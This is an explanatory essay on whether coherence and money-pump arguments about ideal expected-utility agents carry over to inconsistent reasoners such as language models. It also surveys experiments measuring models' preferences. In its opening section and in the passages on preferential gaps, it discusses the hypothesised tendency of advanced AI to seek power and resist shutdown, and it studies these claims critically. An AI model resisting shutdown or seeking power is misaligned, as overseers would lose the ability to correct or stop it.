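# Do alignment arguments about ideally consistent agents apply to inconsistent ones?

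## What a consistent agent is, and the ways real reasoners fall short

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want. Much of its theory dates from before there were capable systems to study, so researchers reasoned about an idealised agent whose beliefs never contradict each other and whose choices follow expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice under risk. This idealisation is convenient because researchers can prove theorems about it. Neither people nor language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, fit this description. Researchers have not settled how much of what they proved about the ideal agent holds for inconsistent ones, and the answer may differ from argument to argument.

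The question concerns four arguments. The first is that a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if maximising expected utility, because otherwise others could lead it through a series of trades that leave it worse off with nothing in return (a "money pump"). Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a main source for this argument. The second comes from Löb's theorem, which states that a sufficiently strong formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" already proves P. A reasoner that acts on proofs therefore cannot establish in general that whatever it proves is true. The third is that agents with most goals would seek power, since money, hardware and influence help with almost any aim. The fourth is that capable agents would resist shutdown, because they could do little to achieve their goals once switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes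 in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that writers on AI typically argue for power-seeking and shutdown resistance from the expected utility claim. If that claim fails, those two arguments hold only if they can be made without it.

### Three layers of the ideal

We can represent an agent's yes-or-no beliefs as the set of all sentences it accepts. The set is logically consistent if no contradiction follows from it, meaning that the world could be such that every sentence in the set is true. The usual models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* surveys, also require the set to be closed under logic, so that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. This idealisation is called logical omniscience. An omniscient agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic believes everything provable from them, including theorems nobody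 has found yet. Consistency is a much weaker requirement. A schoolchild who knows the rules of arithmetic but has no opinion on whether 1,001 is prime isn't logically omniscient, but hasn't contradicted anything.

The next layer replaces yes-or-no belief with degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Write W for the set of all possibilities. The degrees are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability:

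- Pr(A) ≥ 0
- Pr(W) = 1
- Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B), if A and B cannot both be true

It follows that a contradiction has probability 0, and that if E entails F, then F is at least as probable as E. Following the second rule reliably again requires logical omniscience, because an agent that has not noticed that E entails F can follow it only by luck.

An agent's preferences rank lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A ≽ B means the agent ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A, and pA + (1−p)B is a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic list of axioms for consistent preferences in the 1940s.

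| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Between a holiday in Cardiff and one in Bangkok, the agent has a favourite or counts them exactly equal |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C | Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa |
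| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C | A high enough chance of the best option outweighs the risk of the worst, and a low enough chance does not | Someone crosses a road to pick up a $10 bill, at a minute risk of death |
| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides leaves the ranking as it was | Whoever prefers Cardiff to Bangkok prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to one between Bangkok and Amsterdam |

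Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(oₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that lottery L yields outcome oₖ. An agent with such a function has an expected utility representation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how utilities can be derived from preferences. An agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) is the break-even chance of Cardiff, at which the agent finds a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The scale is arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would serve as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. Continuity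 guarantees that a break-even chance exists. Independence lets us substitute the lottery for Bangkok inside any larger gamble, and completeness and transitivity give every lottery a place on the same scale.

Completeness and transitivity alone imply much less. For a finite set of options, they yield a ranking, which any numbers in the right order can represent. Averages of these numbers are meaningless. For example, an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If we renumber the 5 as 10, the ranking of the options stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average. This distinction matters when reading about AI, where "coherent" has no fixed meaning. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which elicits preferences from language models, uses "coherent preferences" for those that are complete and transitive, and treats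 expected utility as a further property.

The theorem also leaves open how the agent makes its choices. A system might calculate with an explicit utility function, or it might only choose as if it did. Bales (2023) uses the weaker "as if" reading in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, on the grounds that it is enough for predicting behaviour.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

People call a reasoner inconsistent for quite different reasons, and a result that survives one sort of inconsistency may not survive another.

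Contradictory beliefs are the most familiar kind of inconsistency. Suppose a traveller believes that the wedding is on Thursday, that her flight leaves the day before the wedding, and that her flight leaves on Tuesday. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. She may never have assigned a probability to anything, and her preferences may be perfectly consistent, with a clear ranking of arriving early, arriving on time and missing the ceremony.

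A reasoner can also have inconsistent probabilities without having contradictory beliefs. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and the chance of no rain at 0.5. These add up to 1.1, which breaks the axioms of probability, but he doesn't fully believe either that it will rain or that it won't.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains an example of cyclic preferences. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when he can't taste a difference he prefers less sugar. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there he prefers the sweeter cup. So he prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. He knows how much sugar is in each cup, and the example involves no probabilities because every option is certain.

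A preferential gap is a lack of preference that a small improvement to one option does not remove. In Thornley's example, an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album prefers neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. This shows that the agent was not indifferent, because an agent indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills would prefer whichever pot gained an extra dollar. Preferential gaps violate completeness, so they rule out an expected utility representation, as cycles do.

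An agent can close a gap by adding a missing ranking, but it can remove a cycle only by giving up a preference it already has. For this reason, many philosophers do not consider gaps irrational. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but does not require it to judge everything. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other rules. An experimenter who records every "no preference" as indifference can easily mistake a gap for a failure of transitivity. The agent will appear to be indifferent between the egg-plus-dollar and the album, and between the album and the plain egg, while preferring the egg-plus-dollar to the plain egg.

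Finally, answers can vary between runs or wordings. Language models usually draw each word partly at random, so a model may answer that 1,001 is prime in one run and that it is 7 × 11 × 13 in the next, or change its answer when the user rephrases the question. Everything it writes within each run may still be logically consistent. The axioms apply to an agent's beliefs and preferences at one time, so whether variation breaks them depends on whether it makes sense to attribute a single set of beliefs to the model across runs. Some variation is harmless either way, because an agent that is indifferent between two options, or does not rank them, may pick at random without acting against any preference. A perfectly repeatable system can also be inconsistent, such as a program that always assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain.

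### "Ought to be coherent" and "will be coherent"

Gustafsson defends the expected utility axioms as requirements of rationality, which is a claim about how agents ought to be. The alignment arguments depend on a prediction, and Thornley complains that writers on AI safety start from money-pump arguments for the norm and conclude that advanced agents *will* satisfy the axioms.

People clearly don't always reason as a consistent agent would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probability theory does not accurately describe how people behave and is meant to tell them how they should reason. For preferences, the best-known evidence is the economist Maurice Allais's paradox. Imagine a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when offered a choice between 33 tickets paying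 $2,500 and 34 tickets paying $2,400, with nothing on the rest, many of the same people choose the $2,500. The two problems differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same whichever option one chooses, so independence requires the same choice both times. These preferences contain no cycle and no gap, and many people who hold them see nothing wrong with them on reflection. Because of such results, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard model with known empirical failures.

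Being open to loss does not by itself make an AI more consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists roughly what has to be true before an agent reforms itself. The agent must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, face a realistic risk of a loss large enough to be worth attention, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its preferences. Developers could correct the preferences instead. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherent preferences, but that it may be too weak to matter much of the time.

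Bales is sceptical too, and points to company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director's preferences are transitive, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards face fierce competition and still vote by majority, presumably because the cycle seldom harms them or because voting has other benefits. Exact expected utility maximisation is also computationally intractable for an agent with a fine-grained picture of the world, and making preferences coherent takes effort that could go into, say, understanding financial markets. Bales still expects optimisation to push advanced systems towards approximating the ideal, perhaps mostly in situations they meet often.

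This seems about right as a default, though much depends on what counts as "approximately". It also does not depend on whether rationality requires coherent preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) denies that it does, but training might still remove an AI's preferential gaps, whether or not they were irrational. Or designers might put gaps in deliberately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe systems should depart from the standard axioms.

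### When a result transfers

Whether a theorem about ideal agents tells us anything about real ones comes down to three questions.

If a proof uses consistency, it matters which layer it uses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an "if and only if", so an agent that breaks any one of the four axioms has no expected utility representation. Löb's theorem concerns what formal systems can prove, so the coffee drinker's cyclic preferences don't exempt him from it. Sometimes the dependence is indirect. Thornley observes that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so refuting completeness also removes their support for the other three axioms.

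An exact theorem does not show whether a small violation of its conditions changes its conclusion only a little. If Bales is right that advanced systems will approximate the ideal, this is the question that matters most in practice. In classical logic, a single contradiction among a million beliefs entails every sentence in the language. A bettor who assigns probability 0.51 to rain and 0.50 to no rain is also inconsistent, but if he pays 51 cents and 50 cents for bets that each return one dollar if they win, he loses exactly one cent whatever the weather.

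When an assumption is dropped, a weaker theorem often still holds. Bales cites formal models of agents that do without continuity, and others that do without both continuity and completeness. He worries that the fewer axioms a model keeps, the less we may be able to infer from it about what an agent will do. The weaker theorem can therefore be sound but too weak to support the alignment argument that relied on the original. For example, if all that remains is a ranking of outcomes, nothing follows about how the agent weighs a small chance of disaster against a likely gain. An argument that the agent would gamble on a bid for power would then need other support.

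## Money pumps: from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

The money-pump argument for expected utility has two premises. The first is that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. If both are true, sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

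Thornley traces the claim about dominated strategies to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who presented von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". On Thornley's reading, Omohundro overlooked two of the four axioms. He assumed that a ranking without cycles is transitive and that a transitive ranking is complete, which rules out preferential gaps. He also ignored continuity. Writers on AI safety repeated versions of the claim for about fifteen years afterwards.

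### Pumps that work

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay 10 cents for each improvement. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a quince for the apple plus 10 cents, then a pear for the quince plus 10 cents, then an apple for the pear plus 10 cents. The agent accepts every time and ends up with an apple, 30 cents poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start over. Gustafsson opens his book with a version from 1955, in which a dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap between three job contracts that differ in rank and salary.

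This pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can use backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. It would buy back the apple if it ever held the pear, so taking the pear means ending up with an apple and 30 cents less. It would rather stop at the quince, so it makes an ordinary purchase, paying 10 cents for a fruit it prefers to the one it had.

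Gustafsson gets around this by asking for the money upfront. The trader makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealings:

1. Pay 10 cents and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a pear.
3. Swap the apple for a quince.

An agent that refuses all three offers keeps its apple for free. But if it is offered the quince, it will take it. Refusing the pear therefore means ending up with the quince, and the agent prefers the pear, so it would take the pear. Refusing to pay then means ending up with the pear, and the agent prefers the apple, even at a cost of 10 cents. Because it looks ahead, it pays for an apple it already owned. By adding rounds, Gustafsson can make it pay more than $1,000,000.

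A similar pump works against some violations of independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket for the one-in-three chance, which is decided in two draws. She has a two-in-three chance of getting through the first draw, and then a one-in-two chance of winning the prize in the second. If she gets through the first draw, a trader will offer her $1 million for the ticket, and she knows that she will accept. Her ticket is therefore in effect a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less. So before the first draw she pays the trader a small fee not to make the offer, although she could have refused it for nothing.

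This pump works without assuming completeness or transitivity. Gustafsson uses those assumptions to establish the stronger form of independence that expected utility theory requires, which also rules out indifference or a preferential gap between the two mixed lotteries. Thornley is therefore right that the case for the independence axiom depends on completeness, but an agent with an outright reversal like the one described here can be exploited even if her preferences are incomplete.

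There is no true money pump against agents who violate Continuity. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. This person will pay a fixed fee to remove even a tiny risk of death. Gustafsson counts this as only almost a money pump, because the person gets something for the fee. Bales concludes that exploitation arguments don't support all four axioms. He also doubts that advanced AI would avoid paying such fees. A system that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might pay to remove any chance of it, and it isn't clear that anyone could easily exploit this.

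### What the cited theorems prove

Many writers present the claim about dominated strategies as a theorem, or as the conclusion of a family of theorems. Thornley looked up the theorems they cite and found that none states it.

| Theorem | What it shows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences have an expected utility representation if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Does not mention dominated strategies |
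| Savage | A similar result, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | Does not mention dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem, also starting from axioms about preferences | Does not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book | Degrees of belief that break the axioms of probability expose the agent to a sure loss | Constrains beliefs and not preferences |
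| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | Mentions neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does connect dominated strategies with expected utility. It just doesn't apply to an agent with gaps.

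The title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* annoyed several commenters. One critic said that a coherence theorem is any theorem that derives a property of an agent from principles the agent follows, so of course such theorems exist. The critic compared the title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. That complaint about the title seems fair, but it doesn't repair the premise, which is about all agents without an expected utility representation, including those with gaps in their preferences.

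Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing steps. He argued that the money pump against cyclic preferences establishes transitivity. To establish completeness, he proposed that a trader could swap any two goods the agent can't rank, in whichever direction the pump requires, because the agent would have no preference against the swap. The complete class theorem would then supply the rest of the argument for maximising expected utility. Thornley replied that ruling out cycles doesn't establish transitivity, and that an agent with incomplete preferences needn't accept the swaps.

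### Pumping an agent with a gap

The pump for completeness, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has three options. To use Thornley's egg and album again, let A be the egg and a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A.

- **Node 1:** keep A, or swap it for B.
- **Node 2, reached only by swapping:** keep B, or swap it for A−.

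At node 1 the agent has no preference between A and B, so it may swap. At node 2 it has no preference between B and A−, so it may swap again. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg alone (A−) when it could have had the egg and the dollar (A). An agent that was indifferent between A and B would not make the second swap, because the missing dollar would make it prefer the album (B) to A−.

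But the agent with the gap doesn't have to make both trades. It may stop at the album, and then the trader has only swapped an album for an egg and a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. Having turned down A, the agent would then refuse A− and keep B. It wouldn't be giving up anything it prefers, since it doesn't prefer A− to B.

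Thornley also proves that, under certain assumptions, the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against a preference only if the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A for a choice between two worse options.

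Gustafsson has a second money pump against agents with incomplete preferences, designed to leave the agent no choice. The agent starts with A and, as before, accepting any offer ends the dealings. Suppose the agent has a preferential gap between A and B that remains even if either option changes in value by a dollar or two.

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay $1.

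At the last offer, the agent could either accept or refuse. If it refuses B at offer 3, it may therefore end up with B less $1, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to B. A cautious agent therefore takes B. This makes offer 2 a choice between A less $2 and B, and the agent could again choose either. So if it refuses to pay $1 at the start, it may end up paying $2, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to A less $1. A cautious agent therefore pays $1 at the start to keep A, which it could have kept for free.

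An agent with Thornley's policy doesn't need this caution. It knows that it would never take B less a dollar after turning down B, so it can refuse every offer and keep A. To block this response, Gustafsson relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree still within reach. On this principle, once A is gone, the fact that the agent could have kept it is no reason to refuse A−. He grants that the pump would fail if rationality required agents to stick to a plan unless they preferred to abandon it, but he sees no reason to think it does.

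Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but as Thornley points out, a prediction about AI also depends on whether advanced AIs will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. It's hard to see why they would. Even on Gustafsson's view, an AI can always keep B at node 2 of Chang's pump without being irrational, and if it does, it never loses the dollar.

### Would the gaps close?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested another rule, that agents with gaps should trade only for something they strictly prefer. Thornley notes that this stops Chang's pump at node 1 but fails when the trader improves the last option instead of worsening it. Suppose the agent can swap A for B, and then B for A+, which is better than A. It refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer B to A, so it never gets A+.

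Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. In their example, an agent with a mushroom pizza can't rank mushroom against anchovy, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Someone may later offer it pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. If the agent commits in advance to making certain swaps, it can sometimes get pepperoni when it would otherwise have ended up with mushroom, without changing its chance of ending up with anchovy. Enough commitments of this kind amount to a complete ranking.

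Thornley answered that an agent can compare whole sequences of trades and discard any that another sequence beats. It then gets the pepperoni without acquiring a new preference. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley replied that an agent that doesn't know about the pepperoni won't see a reason to change its preferences either. This is true, but a designer or a training process might change the agent's preferences from outside in response to the loss. Thornley accepts that training may make such a change hard to avoid, so the disagreement is now largely about how training works.

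*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalises the policy. At each point, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable by its preferences and that no other acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier. Petersen shows that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds for agents that use backward induction and for those that stick to their original plan, even when chance affects the outcome. It also holds for agents that make a new plan at every step, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.

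Petersen thinks that a rule like this doesn't itself complete the agent's preferences over time. In Petersen's example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. The case is harder when the agent meets options it had never considered. Here Petersen proves a limit on how complete the preferences can become in decision trees without chance events, assuming that preference and comparability are both transitive. The options then fall into classes, such that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. However many choices the agent faces, its choice will remain arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

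A reply beneath Petersen's article objects that the rule completes the preferences at the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, the reply argues, it acts just like an agent with complete preferences, and people who want gaps in preferences to make shutdown safe care about how the agent acts. This seems right for a single run, but over many separate choices the two kinds of agent can behave differently. An agent that always chooses A over A−, but varies its choice between A and B, and between A− and B, is not maximising any single utility function over those options.

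### What the policy needs

The policy works for an agent whose preferences have gaps but are otherwise orderly. When the fruit agent, whose preferences aren't orderly, follows the policy and gets the upfront offers again, it refuses to pay 10 cents. It then can't take the pear, because it prefers the apple less 10 cents, which it has just turned down. Nor can it take the quince, because it prefers the pear. It keeps its apple and loses nothing, but only by refusing a quince that it preferred to the apple, whereas the agent with the egg never had to go against a preference.

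Petersen's rule doesn't cover the fruit agent. The proofs assume strong acyclicity, which means that if an agent finds each option in a chain at least as good as the next, it doesn't strictly prefer the last option to the first. This condition is weaker than transitivity because it allows an agent to prefer A to B and B to C while having a gap between A and C.

That agent can lose money if it doesn't know which trades it will be offered. Offered A or C, it may pick C. The trader then charges it a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A, so it ends up with A but two cents poorer. The policy would stop it from buying B, which is worse than the A it turned down, but the agent would then be acting against its preference for B over C. When a commenter raised this case, Thornley answered that an agent that knew the offers in advance would choose A straight away. He added that he had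 become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume such knowledge when predicting what advanced AI will do, and that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

This matters because foresight plays a different role in the two debates. When we ask whether preferential gaps are irrational, we can blame a loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. But if we want to predict what an AI will be like after long exposure to surprise offers, the losses matter whatever their cause. Complete preferences don't prevent losses from surprises, however. Thornley points out that even an expected utility maximiser can turn down A expecting something better, then find that its only options are A− and something even worse.

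The agent also needs a memory. An AI with no memory between sessions could swap the egg and dollar for the album in one session and the album for the egg in the next, losing a dollar. Even with a memory, the policy can rule out sensible choices. Suppose someone chooses a lottery ticket over $50, the ticket loses, and a trader then offers them $49. Taken literally, the policy forbids accepting the $49 because it is worse than the $50 they turned down. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley limited the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. He also agrees that a long and varied enough record would make the agent act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

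Money pumps therefore give an agent much more reason to remove cycles from its preferences than to fill gaps in them. Gustafsson can defend strong acyclicity without assuming completeness. According to Petersen, preferences are strongly acyclic exactly when some complete and transitive ranking extends them. So an agent that removes its cycles to avoid money pumps may keep its gaps, as long as it could fill them consistently.

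### Would an AI care, and would it matter?

Bales questions the premise that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies, even where a money pump works in theory. An AI loses something to a pump only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. In real life, most exploitation relies on other means, such as fraudsters' lies, employers' economic power and states' threats of force. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is still exposed to these.

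Removing a cycle may also look like a bad idea to the agent that has it. Suppose the fruit agent designs a successor and breaks the cycle by making it prefer apples to quinces. The successor will pay to swap quinces for apples, which its maker considers the worse fruit. AIs may still remove their cycles, particularly if the losses are frequent, but the claim that they "will not pursue dominated strategies" is too strong.

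The conclusion also has a problem, because we can describe even the agent that paid 30 cents for its own apple as an expected utility maximiser, using a trick that Bales applies to a similar case. Suppose the agent would rather have a quince than an apple at one o'clock, a pear than a quince at two o'clock, and an apple than a pear at three o'clock. These preferences contain no cycle, because an apple at one o'clock and an apple at three o'clock are different outcomes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes the general point that any system, even a robot that only ever twitches, maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to the whole history of what it does and 0 to every other history.

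The claim that "advanced AI will act as if maximising expected utility" therefore predicts nothing until we restrict what the utilities can depend on. Money-pump arguments need the same restriction. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla. The agent is losing money for nothing if it cares only about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades.

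Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one has been pumped. But training could produce an AI that cared about this anyway, and his proposal wouldn't help us predict its behaviour. An expected utility representation doesn't make an AI dangerous either. A trading system that assigned utility 1 to never making an illegal trade, and 0 to everything else, would satisfy all four axioms and would have no use for money beyond what it needed to stay within the law. To forecast an AI's behaviour, we also need to know which outcomes it distinguishes and which it prefers, and for that we have to look at how people built and trained it and at what it chooses.

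## The preferences language models show when made to choose

Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences by making it choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and let them answer only "A" or "B". They concluded that language models have value systems of their own, which become more coherent as the models become more capable.

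### From answers to utilities

The list had 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 possible pairs. An algorithm chose roughly 9,000 pairs that looked most informative, and each of 23 models answered every chosen question 20 times, ten times with each outcome listed first. *Utility Engineering* then fits these answers with a formula named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome has a utility that fluctuates from one answer to the next, with average μ and spread σ, and the higher utility at that moment wins:

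P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large values. If both spreads are 1, an outcome whose average is 1 higher wins 76% of the time, and one whose average is 3 higher wins 98% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula, which other researchers use for the same purpose, gives each outcome a single score θ and sets the probability that x wins to e^θ(x) / (e^θ(x) + e^θ(y)).

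Best-fitting utilities can be found for any set of answers, even coin flips, so researchers test whether the utilities predict answers that weren't used to fit them. In 92.0% of these held-out pairs, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. A program answering at random scored 50.3%. Across the models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

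Cycles also became rarer with scale, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight ways to answer three pairwise questions form a cycle. The low rate is good evidence that the answers follow something like a ranking, though not an exact one. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% cycle rate would mean about 207,000 cycles.

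The evidence for completeness is much weaker. *Utility Engineering* uses confidence as a proxy, meaning how far a model's answers to a question lean one way, and finds that confidence rises with scale. But the models could not answer "neither", so the test could not detect a preferential gap. An even split might mean that the model is indifferent, that it has a gap, or that it always picks the outcome listed first. Slightly improving one of the outcomes would distinguish the first two cases.

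### Stricter tests

Three studies examined models' choices more closely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models judge which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

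| Study | Design | Where choices were orderly | Where they were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 models, 170 portfolios | 86% to 100% of scored triples were transitive | Scores of 0.000 to 0.836 for ignoring position and 0.122 to 0.920 for ignoring an inferior third option (1 is perfect) |
| Wasson and colleagues | 5 models, 60 sets of 21 choices | 36 of 60 sets fitted a single ranking | Only 8 of 60 fitted one decisively, and reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons |
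| Chawla and colleagues | 7 models, 4 tasks with 50 items each | One ranking was enough in 8 of 28 fitted mixtures | A test rejected a single ranking with uniform noise in nearly all cases |

The portfolio choices look the most rational. Whenever one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk than the other, every model favoured it. But when Buchanan and Foster listed the same portfolio twice, as option A and option B, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, meaning they put nearly all their probability on one of the labels. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can change which one the model picks when they are merely close. The transitivity scores don't include this effect, because Buchanan and Foster averaged it out by presenting each pair in both orders.

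Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, this should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. (This condition differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns lotteries.) Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, had the lowest score, 0.122, which a fifteenfold change in the odds would produce. Such a change need not reverse the model's choice, since odds of 150 to 1 and 10 to 1 favour the same portfolio. The ranking of the portfolios is therefore more stable than the strength of the preferences. Models with strong preferences also tend to score worse on this measure, because it doesn't adjust the change in the odds for the strength of the preference.

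Wasson and colleagues used violations of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care for others, at six levels of severity. They read off the probability that each model gave to "1" and to "2" as the start of its reply, instead of sampling many answers. A set of answers passed the weakest test if some ranking of the seven principles agreed with the more probable answer to all 21 questions. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed, whereas random answers would pass about once in 400 sets. Only eight sets passed when the answers that agreed with the ranking each had to have a probability of at least 90%, and six of those came from one model, GPT-5.2.

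The order of the options greatly affected the rankings. For one set of violations, harm to physical welfare was the worst of the seven in Grok's ranking when the options came in one order, and the second-least bad when they came in the other. Rankings might reasonably differ between levels of severity, because the stories differ, but swapping the order of the same two stories changes nothing morally relevant.

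When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all severity levels and both orders, most of this variation disappeared. Four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A ranking fitted to averaged answers may therefore be one that the model doesn't follow in any particular setting.

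### How a good ranking can fail a strict test

The result from Chawla and colleagues seems to contradict *Utility Engineering* most directly, since they reject the idea that models' choices come from one ranking plus noise. Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Write p(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B. The condition is:

If p(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A,C) ≥ the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

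Suppose a model has a single ranking that puts A above B and B above C, with the same kind of noise on every option. It will then choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. A's average lead over C is the sum of the other two leads, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger lead means winning at least as often.

Suppose a model chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. The ranking A, B, C correctly predicts its usual answer to all three questions, and there is no cycle. The model still violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require it to choose A over C at least 99% of the time. A model can therefore do very well on the measures in *Utility Engineering* and still violate this condition, because cycle counts and held-out accuracy depend only on which side of 50% each probability falls, not on how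 far from 50% it is.

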